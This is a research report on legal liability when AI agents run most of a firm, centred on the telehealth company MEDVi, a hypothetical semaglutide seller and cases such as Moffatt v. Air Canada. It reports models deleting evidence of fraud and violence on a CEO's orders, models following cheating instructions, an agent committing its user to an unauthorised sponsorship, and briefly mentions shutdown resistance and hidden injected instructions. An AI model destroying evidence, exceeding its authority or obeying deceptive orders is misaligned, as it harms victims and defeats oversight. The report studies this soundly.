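# Legal accountability when AI agents do nearly all of a firm's work

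## Accountability, liability and the people a firm normally has

Legal accountability in business is the body of rules and institutions through which people answer for harm that a company does. In the United States, those rules developed for companies staffed by people. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, pay damages and commit crimes. But it has always acted through human beings, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law regulates companies by regulating those humans.

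AI agents can now do much of the work that those humans did. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as answering patients or buying advertisements, with little human involvement. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who uses a team of agents instead of hiring staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patent databases for product ideas, and a third writes revenue forecasts for investors. In doing this work, the agents may breach a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead an investor. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and Kolt warns that holding the founder liable for its acts is also difficult.

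Telehealth, the sale of medical care over the internet, is a hard test of whether a person who could have prevented harm is still held accountable for it, because advertising rules, drug law and medical licensing can all apply to a single sale.

### Accountability and liability

People often use "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct to the forum, which can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is not accountability either, because a company can publish everything it does without any particular body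 examining it.

Liability is narrower than accountability. A person is liable when a court or agency can order him to pay, stop doing something or undergo punishment. Either can exist without the other. An insurer may settle a claim against a company without anyone there explaining anything, and a manager may have to explain a mistake to her board and lose her bonus over it even though she broke no law.

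Legal consequences take three main forms. In a civil case, an injured person or a government agency sues, usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or a court order. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence may include prison, though a company cannot be imprisoned. In a licensing case, the state board that authorises a physician, nurse or pharmacist to practise can suspend or revoke the licence. One act can lead to all three. A physician who signs prescriptions for patients she never evaluated may owe damages to one of them, face prosecution and lose her right to practise.

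Five further terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take, where the failure causes harm | A clinic leaves a wet floor unmarked and a visitor breaks a hip |
| Strict liability | Liability without proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness | A manufacturer pays for a fire that a defective heater started, however careful its inspections were |
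| Vicarious liability | Liability of one person or firm for the wrong of another | A courier company pays for the injuries of a pedestrian whom its driver hit on his round |
| State of mind | The knowledge, intent or recklessness that many offences and some civil claims require | A traveller who takes the wrong suitcase by honest mistake has not committed theft |
| Limited liability | The rule that a company's owners ordinarily risk only what they invested in it | A company fails owing $2 million, and its sole shareholder loses the company but keeps her house |

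Limited liability protects owners from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs, so a founder who lies to a customer can be personally liable to that customer. Vicarious liability ordinarily starts from a wrong by someone else. A courier company, for example, is liable because its driver drove badly. If software replaces the driver, it is no longer obvious whose wrong the company is answering for. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI* (2026), sees the same problem in company law generally, which has traditionally needed human acts, knowledge or states of mind to attribute to the firm.

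### What employees contribute besides labour

Employees see misconduct at work and some of them report it, although no statute requires a firm to hire people for that purpose. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026), a study of 2,402 cases, found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. These were frauds against employers, such as false billing. The share could be lower for frauds by companies, because a worker who would report a colleague for stealing may well hesitate to report her employer.

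Employees also refuse some dishonest instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured this with two games, one in which players earn more by reporting higher die rolls and one about declaring income for tax. Some participants wrote instructions, which the researchers gave to human agents and to four large language models, the kind of AI system most agents run on. When told to cheat outright, the humans complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the models complied about 60% to 95% of the time.

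In the same experiments, 95% of participants who reported their own die rolls were honest, but only about 15% of those who set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" chose the fully honest setting. Participants using the dial did not have to tell the machine to lie. An employer who wants a person to lie must usually say so in some form, and the employee who hears it becomes a potential witness. Prosecutors depend on such witnesses when an offence requires a state of mind, because a person who warned the chief executive can testify to what the chief executive knew.

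Managers also guard against deception by dividing knowledge and authority among several people. If one person writes an advertisement, another approves it and a third handles the complaints, a deception can last only if they collude or somebody senior enough overrides the others. ACFE attributed more than half of its cases to missing or overridden controls. The median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an employee did.

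Dividing work among many people can make it hard to assign responsibility when something goes wrong, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bore.

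Licensed professionals on a firm's staff also answer to a licensing body. An in-house pharmacist who receives an improper order has to weigh her employer's displeasure against the possible loss of her licence, a risk her employer cannot remove.

### What goes and what stays when agents replace staff

An agent can refuse an order, but whether it does depends largely on the company that trained it. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages in a simulated firm and told them to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive in the basement and was now bleeding there. The chief executive then asked the agent to delete everything the employee had written that day. The agent deleted incriminating messages in 105 of the 160 runs (ten per model), and in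 85 of those it first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. It tried to get help in only 16 runs.

The scenario is contrived, the prompt pushed hard towards obedience, and newer models have since replaced those tested in both experiments. The differences between models are more informative than the average. Seven models deleted messages every time, and four (two Claude models, o3 and GPT-5.2) never did. Developers can evidently train models to refuse, and some aim to. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, compares the model to a contractor who serves clients but follows the safety codes that protect other people. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require such design in high-stakes settings, especially in government, and call agents without it "AI henchmen". Until the law does, a founder whose agent refuses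 can try another supplier's model the same day. Replacing an employee who refuses takes longer, and she still remembers what she was asked to do after she leaves.

The threats that keep human staff in line have little effect on software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier article by Kolt, notes that an employer can dismiss a human agent, and that disgrace and stigma deter one, whereas an AI agent does not necessarily have the interests that would make such sanctions effective. Giving it those interests could backfire, since an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist shutdown.

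Authority remains divided only in appearance. A founder can set one agent to check another's advertisements, and the check may catch real errors. But the founder writes both agents' instructions and can change either set, so the founder can always override the check. ACFE found this kind of override behind many frauds.

The business still has its founder, customers, vendors and contractors, including the clinicians whose licences it needs. Customers and vendors together supplied about a third of the tips in the fraud study, although a customer usually sees only her own case, not the pattern. An agent cannot take an oath, but its instructions and messages may survive as records if nobody deletes them. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

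### A four-part test

Liability rules can reach people who had no chance of preventing a harm and miss people who did. This report therefore uses "meaningful accountability" to mean that outsiders can identify a person who had the power to prevent the harm, had the information needed to use that power, and faces a consequence that matters to him or her. This is the report's own working test. No court applies it, and a person who fails it may still be liable. The consequence requirement comes from Bovens's definition of accountability, while the power and information requirements resemble conditions that philosophers commonly set for blame.

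Identity comes first because nobody can question a person they can't identify. Suppose the owner of an online pharmacy knowingly ships counterfeit pills. He chose the supplier, reads the complaints and would go to prison if the police found him, but they never find him because he registered the site under a false name.

Suppose a company appoints a contract nurse as its head of patient safety. Her name is on the website, she reads every complaint and her licence is at stake, but she has no power to change the agents' instructions or halt sales. Punishing her would therefore protect no patients. Writers on automation call a person in her position a moral crumple zone.

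Someone can also have control over an agent and much to lose from its misconduct, but not know what it is doing. Suppose a well-known founder can switch off his support agent at any moment and would be ruined by a scandal. For a month the agent wrongly tells patients that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and it closes the tickets of those who complain, so he hears nothing. For certain offences, a court can convict an officer who did not know under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, without deciding whether he should have arranged to find out.

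As for consequence, suppose an owner writes a false advertisement under her own name, sees the complaints arrive and leaves it running. The only penalty anyone seeks is a $50,000 fine, against sales of $10 million, so she budgets for it as a marketing cost.

Under this test, a one-founder firm has an advantage over the ferry company, because the founder is the obvious person to look for and can usually switch the agents off. The founder is more likely to lack information, since there are no longer employees to pass it up.

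### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous system does. Andreas Matthias named this worry the "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine's makers and operators are ordinarily responsible for it because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that they cannot do this with a machine that learns, so society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for AI agents in legal terms. The agent lacks legal personhood and intent, and neither the developer nor the user could predict what it did. The user made a harmless request, which the agent may have departed from because of an error or hidden instructions from a third party.

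The standard reply is that whoever chose to deploy the system is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues for this with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car when it crashed, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and decided to drive. By the same reasoning, a deployer need only foresee the kind of accident, not the particular one, to be responsible, and ignorance is no excuse if the deployer had a duty to find out. Daniel Tigard goes further, as *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes his view. He argues that either responsibility traces back to a human, and there is no gap, or it does not, and the demand for a culprit was misplaced.

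The handbook chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the harm was unforeseeable. This concession seems minor for a business that gives patients a language model to use, because such models are known to give false answers and a wrong dose is an obvious example. An agent that devised a new kind of unlawful scheme would be a harder case the first time, but similar schemes would then be foreseeable. The chapter also argues that a gap need not matter for prevention, since a programmer can repair the system even if nobody is to blame. That is less reassuring when the only person who could order the repair is making money from the fault.

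Courts have so far agreed with the reply. Petrin finds that they hold the companies that develop and deploy AI responsible for the harm it causes, and that negligence and product liability law can still handle these cases. But where a founder has limited liability, a judgment against the company does not by itself make the founder personally liable. The reply also leaves open what a prosecutor must prove. The driver with epilepsy took a known risk, which may amount to recklessness, but he did not intend to hit the cyclist. Where an offence requires intent, the decision to deploy an agent may not be enough to convict.

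## MEDVi, a telehealth firm with two employees

MEDVi is the best-documented business that comes close to Kolt's founder with a team of agents. It sells weight-loss drugs and other prescription products online to US customers. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from an April 2026 New York Times profile, which The Star published in slightly shortened form as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026). The Times had access to the company's accounts to verify its revenue and profit.

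The founder, Matthew Gallagher, taught himself to code as a boy. He previously ran a wristwatch subscription company that hired 60 people and never made a profit. He set up MEDVi from his house in Los Angeles in two months, spending $20,000 on software and the first month's marketing. It opened in September 2024 and gained 300 customers in its first month and 1,000 more in its second. In 2025 it made $401 million in sales and $65 million in net profit, and ended the year with 250,000 customers.

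Most of that money came from compounded versions of two GLP-1 drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of the weight-loss injections Wegovy and Zepbound. Pharmacies mix compounded drugs themselves, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not reviewed them.

The $1.8 billion figure that made MEDVi famous is a projection of its 2026 sales, not a valuation, and the company has never raised outside money. When the Times interviewed Gallagher, he put sales at more than $3 million a day, or roughly $1.1 billion a year, so the projection depended on continued fast growth. He expected that growth to come partly from men's health products, which MEDVi had launched in February.

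MEDVi's two employees are Gallagher and his younger brother Elliot, who joined in April 2025. Elliot's job includes filtering messages so that his brother can concentrate on his priorities. This matters because the firm has no other employee who could pass bad news up to Gallagher. MEDVi also pays two contract engineers, a law firm, an accounting firm and media agencies that buy advertisements. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, also lists account managers.

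Hims & Hers, an older competitor, had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $1 million per employee. The same calculation for MEDVi gives $200 million. But this comparison overstates MEDVi's advantage because it leaves out everyone who works for the companies MEDVi pays fees to.

### Who does the work

EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer* describes MEDVi as a middleman that handles marketing and the website and outsources the care. CareValidate and OpenLoop Health supply most of what it outsources. CareValidate offers software, which The Star calls a "telehealth-in-a-box kit," that connects a seller's customers with doctors who write prescriptions and pharmacies that fill and ship them. OpenLoop runs a similar platform. The table shows which work is done by software and which by people.

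| Function | AI tools | People and outside firms |
|---|---|---|
| Code and website text | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and others | Gallagher, later with two contract engineers |
| Images and video | Midjourney and Runway | Gallagher |
| Linking software systems, analysing sales | Custom agents and other AI systems | Gallagher |
| Customer support | A chatbot | Gallagher's own phone at first, later the platforms' call-handling programs |
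| Placing advertisements | None known | Media agencies and affiliates |
| Law and accounts | AI accounting tools at first | Later a law firm and an accounting firm |
| Deciding whether to prescribe | None known | Clinicians who work through OpenLoop and CareValidate |
| Mixing and shipping drugs | None known | Pharmacies connected to the platforms |
| Compliance | None known | OpenLoop and CareValidate, in Gallagher's plan |

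So AI runs only part of MEDVi. As Gallagher told the Times, "It's not an AI company, but I did it with AI." AI let him do the work of a marketing department, a web team and a support desk, but human clinicians and pharmacies do the medical work. He could pay for access to them because other companies had already built the networks.

Gallagher's AI failed most visibly in customer support. The chatbot sometimes made up prices, which he honoured, and it told customers that MEDVi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. Whenever a customer asked for a human, it transferred the call to Gallagher's mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 such calls before he brought in the platforms' programs. The calls were a nuisance, but Gallagher learned from them what was going wrong, and he lost that source of information when he stopped taking them.

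Having a human prescriber doesn't guarantee a thorough examination. Perrone (2026), in *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*, reports that nearly all telehealth visits begin with a questionnaire about the customer's medical history and the drugs they are interested in. According to EMARKETER, many people say they could get a prescription approved on MEDVi's platform by entering a false weight. If these customers' accounts are accurate, a clinician approved those requests based on an answer that nobody had checked.

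Patients would also have struggled to learn from MEDVi's website who was treating them. In early April 2026 the site named two physicians but attributed the care to OpenLoop's clinicians. Buntz found that the two physicians' practices had links to CareValidate. MEDVi removed both physicians from the site on 10 April, after Buntz asked them for comment.

It is less clear who was supposed to check the advertising. Gallagher planned to leave compliance to the two platforms, but OpenLoop, in its defence to a customer's lawsuit over tablets bought through MEDVi, says it provided software, administrative support and a network of independent clinicians, while MEDVi controlled the messaging and the first contact with patients. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) examines filings from several cases, including this one. Both accounts may be sincere, since a founder can believe that he has bought compliance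 along with the clinicians while the supplier believes that the advertisements were never its responsibility.

### Altered patients, invented doctors and a warning from the FDA

Journalists at the technology site Futurism first examined MEDVi's marketing in May 2025. Harrison Dupré recounts in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy* that they looked for the origin of the before-and-after photographs on the company's website. "Michael P", who had supposedly lost 48 pounds with MEDVi's help, was a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol. The Daily Mail and Bored Panda had featured his pictures in 2017 and 2018, years before MEDVi existed, and somebody had since changed his face, apparently with AI. The pictures of "Sandra K" came from a 2021 Newsweek article. One doctor whom MEDVi's website presented as a partner told Futurism that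 he had nothing to do with the company and wanted his name removed.

Gallagher acknowledged to the Times that the early site had used other people's photographs with changed faces. The Times reported that he replaced them with pictures of real customers after hiring his brother, but Harrison Dupré disputes that the new pictures show real customers. An archived copy of the site from March 2026 again shows a Melissa C, a Sandra K and a Michael P, now with different bodies and faces. Some of the pictures have flaws typical of AI images, such as fingers that merge into a phone. These flaws are good evidence that software made the pictures, but not of who put them on the site.

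The FDA sent MEDVi a warning letter on 20 February 2026, six weeks before the Times profile. The agency alleged misbranding, the offence of selling a drug with false or misleading labeling or, in some cases, advertising. According to Buntz, it objected to two kinds of claim on medvi.io. The site suggested that MEDVi compounded the drugs itself, for instance by showing vials and bottles with its name on them. It also described the products with phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which in the FDA's view falsely implied that the agency had approved or evaluated them.

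A compounded drug can contain the same active ingredient as an approved one, so the phrase in the second objection could be literally true and still mislead a buyer about whether anyone has tested the compounded product. An advertising agent that checked only for factual accuracy might let it through.

The FDA's warning letter to MEDVi contains allegations, not a court's findings. The FDA threatened to seize the drugs or seek an injunction if MEDVi did not correct the violations, but it appears to have done neither. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* describes the batch of 30 letters that included MEDVi's. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that 25 more went to telehealth companies in June.

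On 3 April, the day after the Times published its profile, Buntz searched for "medvi" in Meta's public ad library and found more than 5,000 active advertisements, many under the names of physicians who apparently do not exist. The Facebook page of a "Dr. Robert Whitworth" promoted an erectile dysfunction drug and gave a Montana address that does not seem to exist either. Facebook listed the page as an entertainment website. Another advertiser went by "Professor Albust Dongledore". Several of these personas recited identical scripts. In the Business Insider investigation *Medvi, the AI-powered telehealth company, is fueled by ads from doctors*, Newsham (2026) identified further examples, including a "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" with an Angolan telephone number.

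### Gallagher's defence

Gallagher responded in a statement on 8 April, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*. He said that MEDVi's real address is medvi.org, and that the site the FDA cited, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate, an outside marketer paid for sending customers to a company. He said the site contained outdated text, which MEDVi had the affiliate remove. "My company MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA," he added.

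Several facts cast doubt on this. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" in Delaware ("dba" means "doing business as"), and Buntz notes that it gives a MEDVi email address. When Futurism looked at medvi.io in 2025, the site carried no notice that an affiliate ran it and gave an address at medvi.org for questions. MEDVi did not answer when Harrison Dupré asked who the affiliate was and when it had taken over the site.

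None of this proves that Gallagher controlled medvi.io in December 2025, the date the FDA's findings refer to, because the site could have changed hands. More importantly, MEDVi itself engaged in at least one of the practices the FDA objected to, on Gallagher's own site, medvi.org. Archived copies show that its homepage displayed MEDVi-branded bottles that December but not after the letter. In April, a working page on the site still showed a MEDVi-branded bottle of tirzepatide tablets.

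Gallagher gave a similar answer about the invented doctors. He told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of MEDVi's advertising went through affiliates. He said the company's policy required advertisements to disclose when an actor or AI portrayed a doctor, and that it worked to take down affiliates' advertisements that broke this rule. In the statement, he wrote that MEDVi had only "recently become aware" of such advertisements and had since prohibited them.

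Buntz finds this hard to reconcile with Gallagher's posts on X on 3 April, in which he was already mocking his critics and likening the doctors to the stock photographs that advertisers have always used. But Gallagher could honestly have written those posts if he had learned of the problem on 2 April. The small print on MEDVi's website is more awkward for him, because it warned that people in advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". If that notice was there before the journalists called, somebody at MEDVi had foreseen such advertisements.

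He could evidently get some of the advertisements taken down once he tried. After Newsham raised the matter with him, the number of active advertisements fell from over 5,000 to roughly 2,800, although affiliates or Meta may have removed some on their own.

How MEDVi paid for customers may explain why he hadn't tried sooner. According to Keeler, one affiliate agency had a contract for a fee on each customer it delivered, and it claimed in a suit over unpaid invoices that it brought MEDVi tens of millions of dollars in revenue a month. Under those terms, advertisements that sell more earn more for both the affiliate and MEDVi, whether or not anyone at MEDVi reads them.

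By Gallagher's account, contracts with other people separated him from the misleading advertisements. AI made it cheap to produce a fake doctor, but his defence would be the same if the affiliates had hired actors. Under the four-part test, he is easy to identify and, as sole owner, could have stopped paying any affiliate, but he disputes that he had the information.

MEDVi has so far faced modest consequences for a company of its size. Private plaintiffs have sued it over texts and emails that promoted its drugs, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, does not appear to have sued it. Perrone reported in September 2026 that the FTC's latest telehealth suit accuses Hims & Hers of disclosing customers' health data, enrolling them in subscriptions that were hard to cancel and bypassing live consultations with doctors. Hims disputes the claims.

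### What agents can do for such a firm now

Gallagher started with the AI of 2024, and a founder who copied him today would have much better tools. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and building and testing a website among the jobs its agent can take over, all of which are routine for an online shop. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates ordinary computer software, and took about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that gets some of these jobs wrong can still be useful if a person notices the mistakes.

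A score for operating software does not measure how well an agent judges whether an advertisement is misleading. A second agent that reviewed the first one's advertisements might also approve the phrase about active ingredients, especially if both ran on the same model and so tended to make the same mistakes.

Agents can now do most of the daily work of a telehealth storefront, the consumer-facing brand that advertises and takes payment, and they can produce more output than any founder could read. They cannot lawfully replace the clinicians, because only a licensed human can prescribe.

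### The example firm

MEDVi's case is hard to use as a test of the law because the main facts are in dispute and most of the alleged deception involves affiliates, two problems that a hypothetical firm avoids.

A founder is the sole owner of a limited liability company that sells compounded semaglutide, a weekly injection, to patients in the United States. She has no employees and no affiliates. An intake agent gives each patient a questionnaire and summarises the answers. An advertising agent writes and places advertisements, and a support agent answers patients' messages. The founder wrote the instructions for all three agents and can change the instructions or switch the agents off at any time. She looks at sales figures every day but rarely reads what the agents write.

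Five licensed clinicians, all contractors, decide whether to prescribe. They use asynchronous visits, in which a clinician reviews the patient's answers later, without a live conversation. A contracted pharmacy mixes and ships the drug.

The firm receives 24,000 prescription requests a month, or 4,800 for each clinician. A clinician who works 20 eight-hour days a month must decide 240 requests a day, which leaves two minutes for each. If the intake agent left out something important in one summary in a thousand, it would do so for 24 patients every month.

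In incident A, the first of three, the advertising agent publishes an advertisement that describes the compounded drug as FDA-approved. The founder had told the agent to bring in as many new patients as the budget allowed, without mentioning FDA approval. The advertisement runs for two weeks before she sees it. Its claim is more explicit than the one the FDA alleged against MEDVi, whose phrase about active ingredients only implied approval.

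In Incident B, a man writes that he has stopped losing weight and asks what to do. The support agent tells him to double his dose. He does, vomits for several days and is hospitalised with dehydration. No human at the firm had read the exchange. MEDVi's chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it invented a price, but the founder could remedy that by honouring the price.

In incident C, a patient reports on the questionnaire that her mother had medullary thyroid carcinoma, a rare cancer. The label of approved semaglutide rules the drug out for anyone with that family history. The intake agent leaves the mother's cancer out of its summary. The clinician could open the full questionnaire with one click, but reads only the summary and signs the prescription, and the pharmacy ships the drug.

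Incidents B and C are invented and do not come from the reports on MEDVi. The founder did not order any of the three errors and learned of each only after it happened.

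## When an AI agent's act counts as the firm's act

Before a court can hold the example firm liable for any of the three incidents, it has to treat either an agent's act or the founder's failure to act as the firm's own conduct. Lawyers call this step attribution.

Countries differ on whose conduct counts as the company's. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares the rules for corporate crime. An American company is liable for what any employee does within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit, under the doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). English law requires the person who acted to be a senior manager. Both rules require a human to have acted, but when the AI support agent answers a patient, no human has done anything that day.

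### The agent as the firm's tool

One solution is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it writes is the firm's own statement. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US common law, took this view in 2006, when it wrote that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be agents in the legal sense. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Institute limited this to the technology of the time and cited only one article, and that several scholars disagree. But courts have mostly reached the same result. According to Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, they treat a system's output as coming from the company behind it and do not ask whether the AI itself did wrong.

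The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a web page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

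Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not legally responsible for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, and it counted the chatbot among them. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's interpretation, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and odder, since it would also have excused the company from liability for its human staff's mistakes.

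Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. This alone did not win the case. To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It made the statement carelessly.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

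Rivers found all five and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision carries little authority. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to a mailing list of legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. A better-prepared company would have brought its test results and argued that it had been careful. Treating the agent as a tool makes its statement the firm's, but the victim usually still has to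 prove fault.

### Vicarious liability and apparent authority

Under vicarious liability, a firm is liable for an employee's carelessness however well it trained her, so the victim would not have to prove that the firm itself was careless. But the doctrine requires someone other than the firm to commit the wrong, and Petrin notes that under existing law only a human or a legal entity can do so.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) is more optimistic and proposes treating an AI system as an employee whose instructions define the job. A founder who gave broad instructions would then accept broad liability. However, the rule this proposal borrows concerns employees, and the Institute that wrote the rule does not regard software as an agent.

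Even if courts accepted the analogy to employees, firms would dispute its limits. An employer is ordinarily not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", a personal outing unrelated to the job. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares this to an agent that drifts away from its assigned task. That comparison could excuse a firm when its agent behaved most strangely. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt quotes a related warning that if liability depends on how much control operators exercise, they can avoid it by failing to control their programs.

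Apparent authority depends on what the firm led an outsider to believe. For example, a shop that puts someone behind its counter cannot later tell a customer that this person had no power to sell. The same doctrine can make a firm liable for false statements by someone it presented as its representative, and Gervais and Nay think it should cover chatbots. Petrin is sceptical because no precedent treats a non-person as an agent and customers may struggle to show that their reliance on the software was reasonable.

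The doubt about whether reliance is reasonable will probably fade. Rivers thought Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, and a patient whose telehealth firm has only an AI support desk has nowhere else to ask. The lack of precedent is a more serious obstacle, at least until an appeal court or a legislature settles the question.

### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act have recognised contracts made by "electronic agents" for decades. Connecticut's version of the model law, quoted in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024), allows two such agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to deploy the system supplies the intent that a contract needs.

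Gallagher honoured the prices that MEDVi's chatbot invented. If he had refused, a customer could have argued that the chatbot had bound the company to them. The harder disputes concern agents that exceed their instructions. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to spend that much, and whether the sponsorship bound him would depend on which of those facts a court gave more weight.

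These rules determine who is bound by a bargain. They do not make a firm pay for an injury.

### Careless deployment and defective products

A victim can sue over the humans' own conduct without settling the AI agent's legal status. Under the Institute's Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. Kolt suggests in *Governing AI Agents* that a comparable rule could cover people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Ayres and Balkin argue that anyone who uses such a program owes reasonable care, and that replacing an employee with software should not reduce that duty. The law firm FKKS expects courts to examine how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept humans involved and responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise, so light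 supervision that seems acceptable today may look negligent in a few years.

The usual defence is that nobody could have foreseen the agent's exact error. The reply, as with the driver with epilepsy, is that it is enough for the general kind of failure to be foreseeable. Yao accepts that this foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but not that it can divide the blame between the firm that used the agent and the company that developed it.

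A victim could also sue the developer under product liability law, arguing that the design was defective, perhaps because the agent could take high-stakes actions without human approval, or that the developer failed to warn of a known weakness. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service rather than a product, so strict liability mostly did not apply, but that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a family to pursue claims that a chatbot had caused their child's suicide, and the case later settled. But in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial in a suit over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Petrin concludes from such cases that courts will not hold a developer strictly liable just for releasing a system it knows can make mistakes, and that they give weight to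 its warnings and the care it took.

A founder's contract with her vendor may require the vendor to cover her losses, or require her to cover the vendor's. FKKS points out that neither kind of contract binds an injured customer.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

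The section expressly allows other defences. A defendant may still offer evidence about causation, such as proof that the plaintiff was already ill, about whether the harm was foreseeable, and about whether someone else was partly at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis for senators, records that an amendment of 2 September 2025 clarified this.

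The same analysis found no example of a defendant who had used the forbidden argument successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's. AB 316 therefore changed the outcome of few cases, if any. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier analysis of the bill, states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims.

The foreseeability exception could also allow much of what the rule bars. A founder in California can't argue that the agent, rather than her firm, caused the harm, but she can use the same evidence of the agent's independence to argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to act as it did. That argument is weak for a wrong drug dose, which is a familiar kind of error, and stronger for new kinds of misconduct.

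AB 316 applies only to civil cases (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). It does not stop a defendant from arguing that it lacked knowledge where the law requires knowledge.

### When the law requires knowledge or intent

That plea of ignorance raises the hardest problem of attribution. Diamantis makes most of the following argument in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*.

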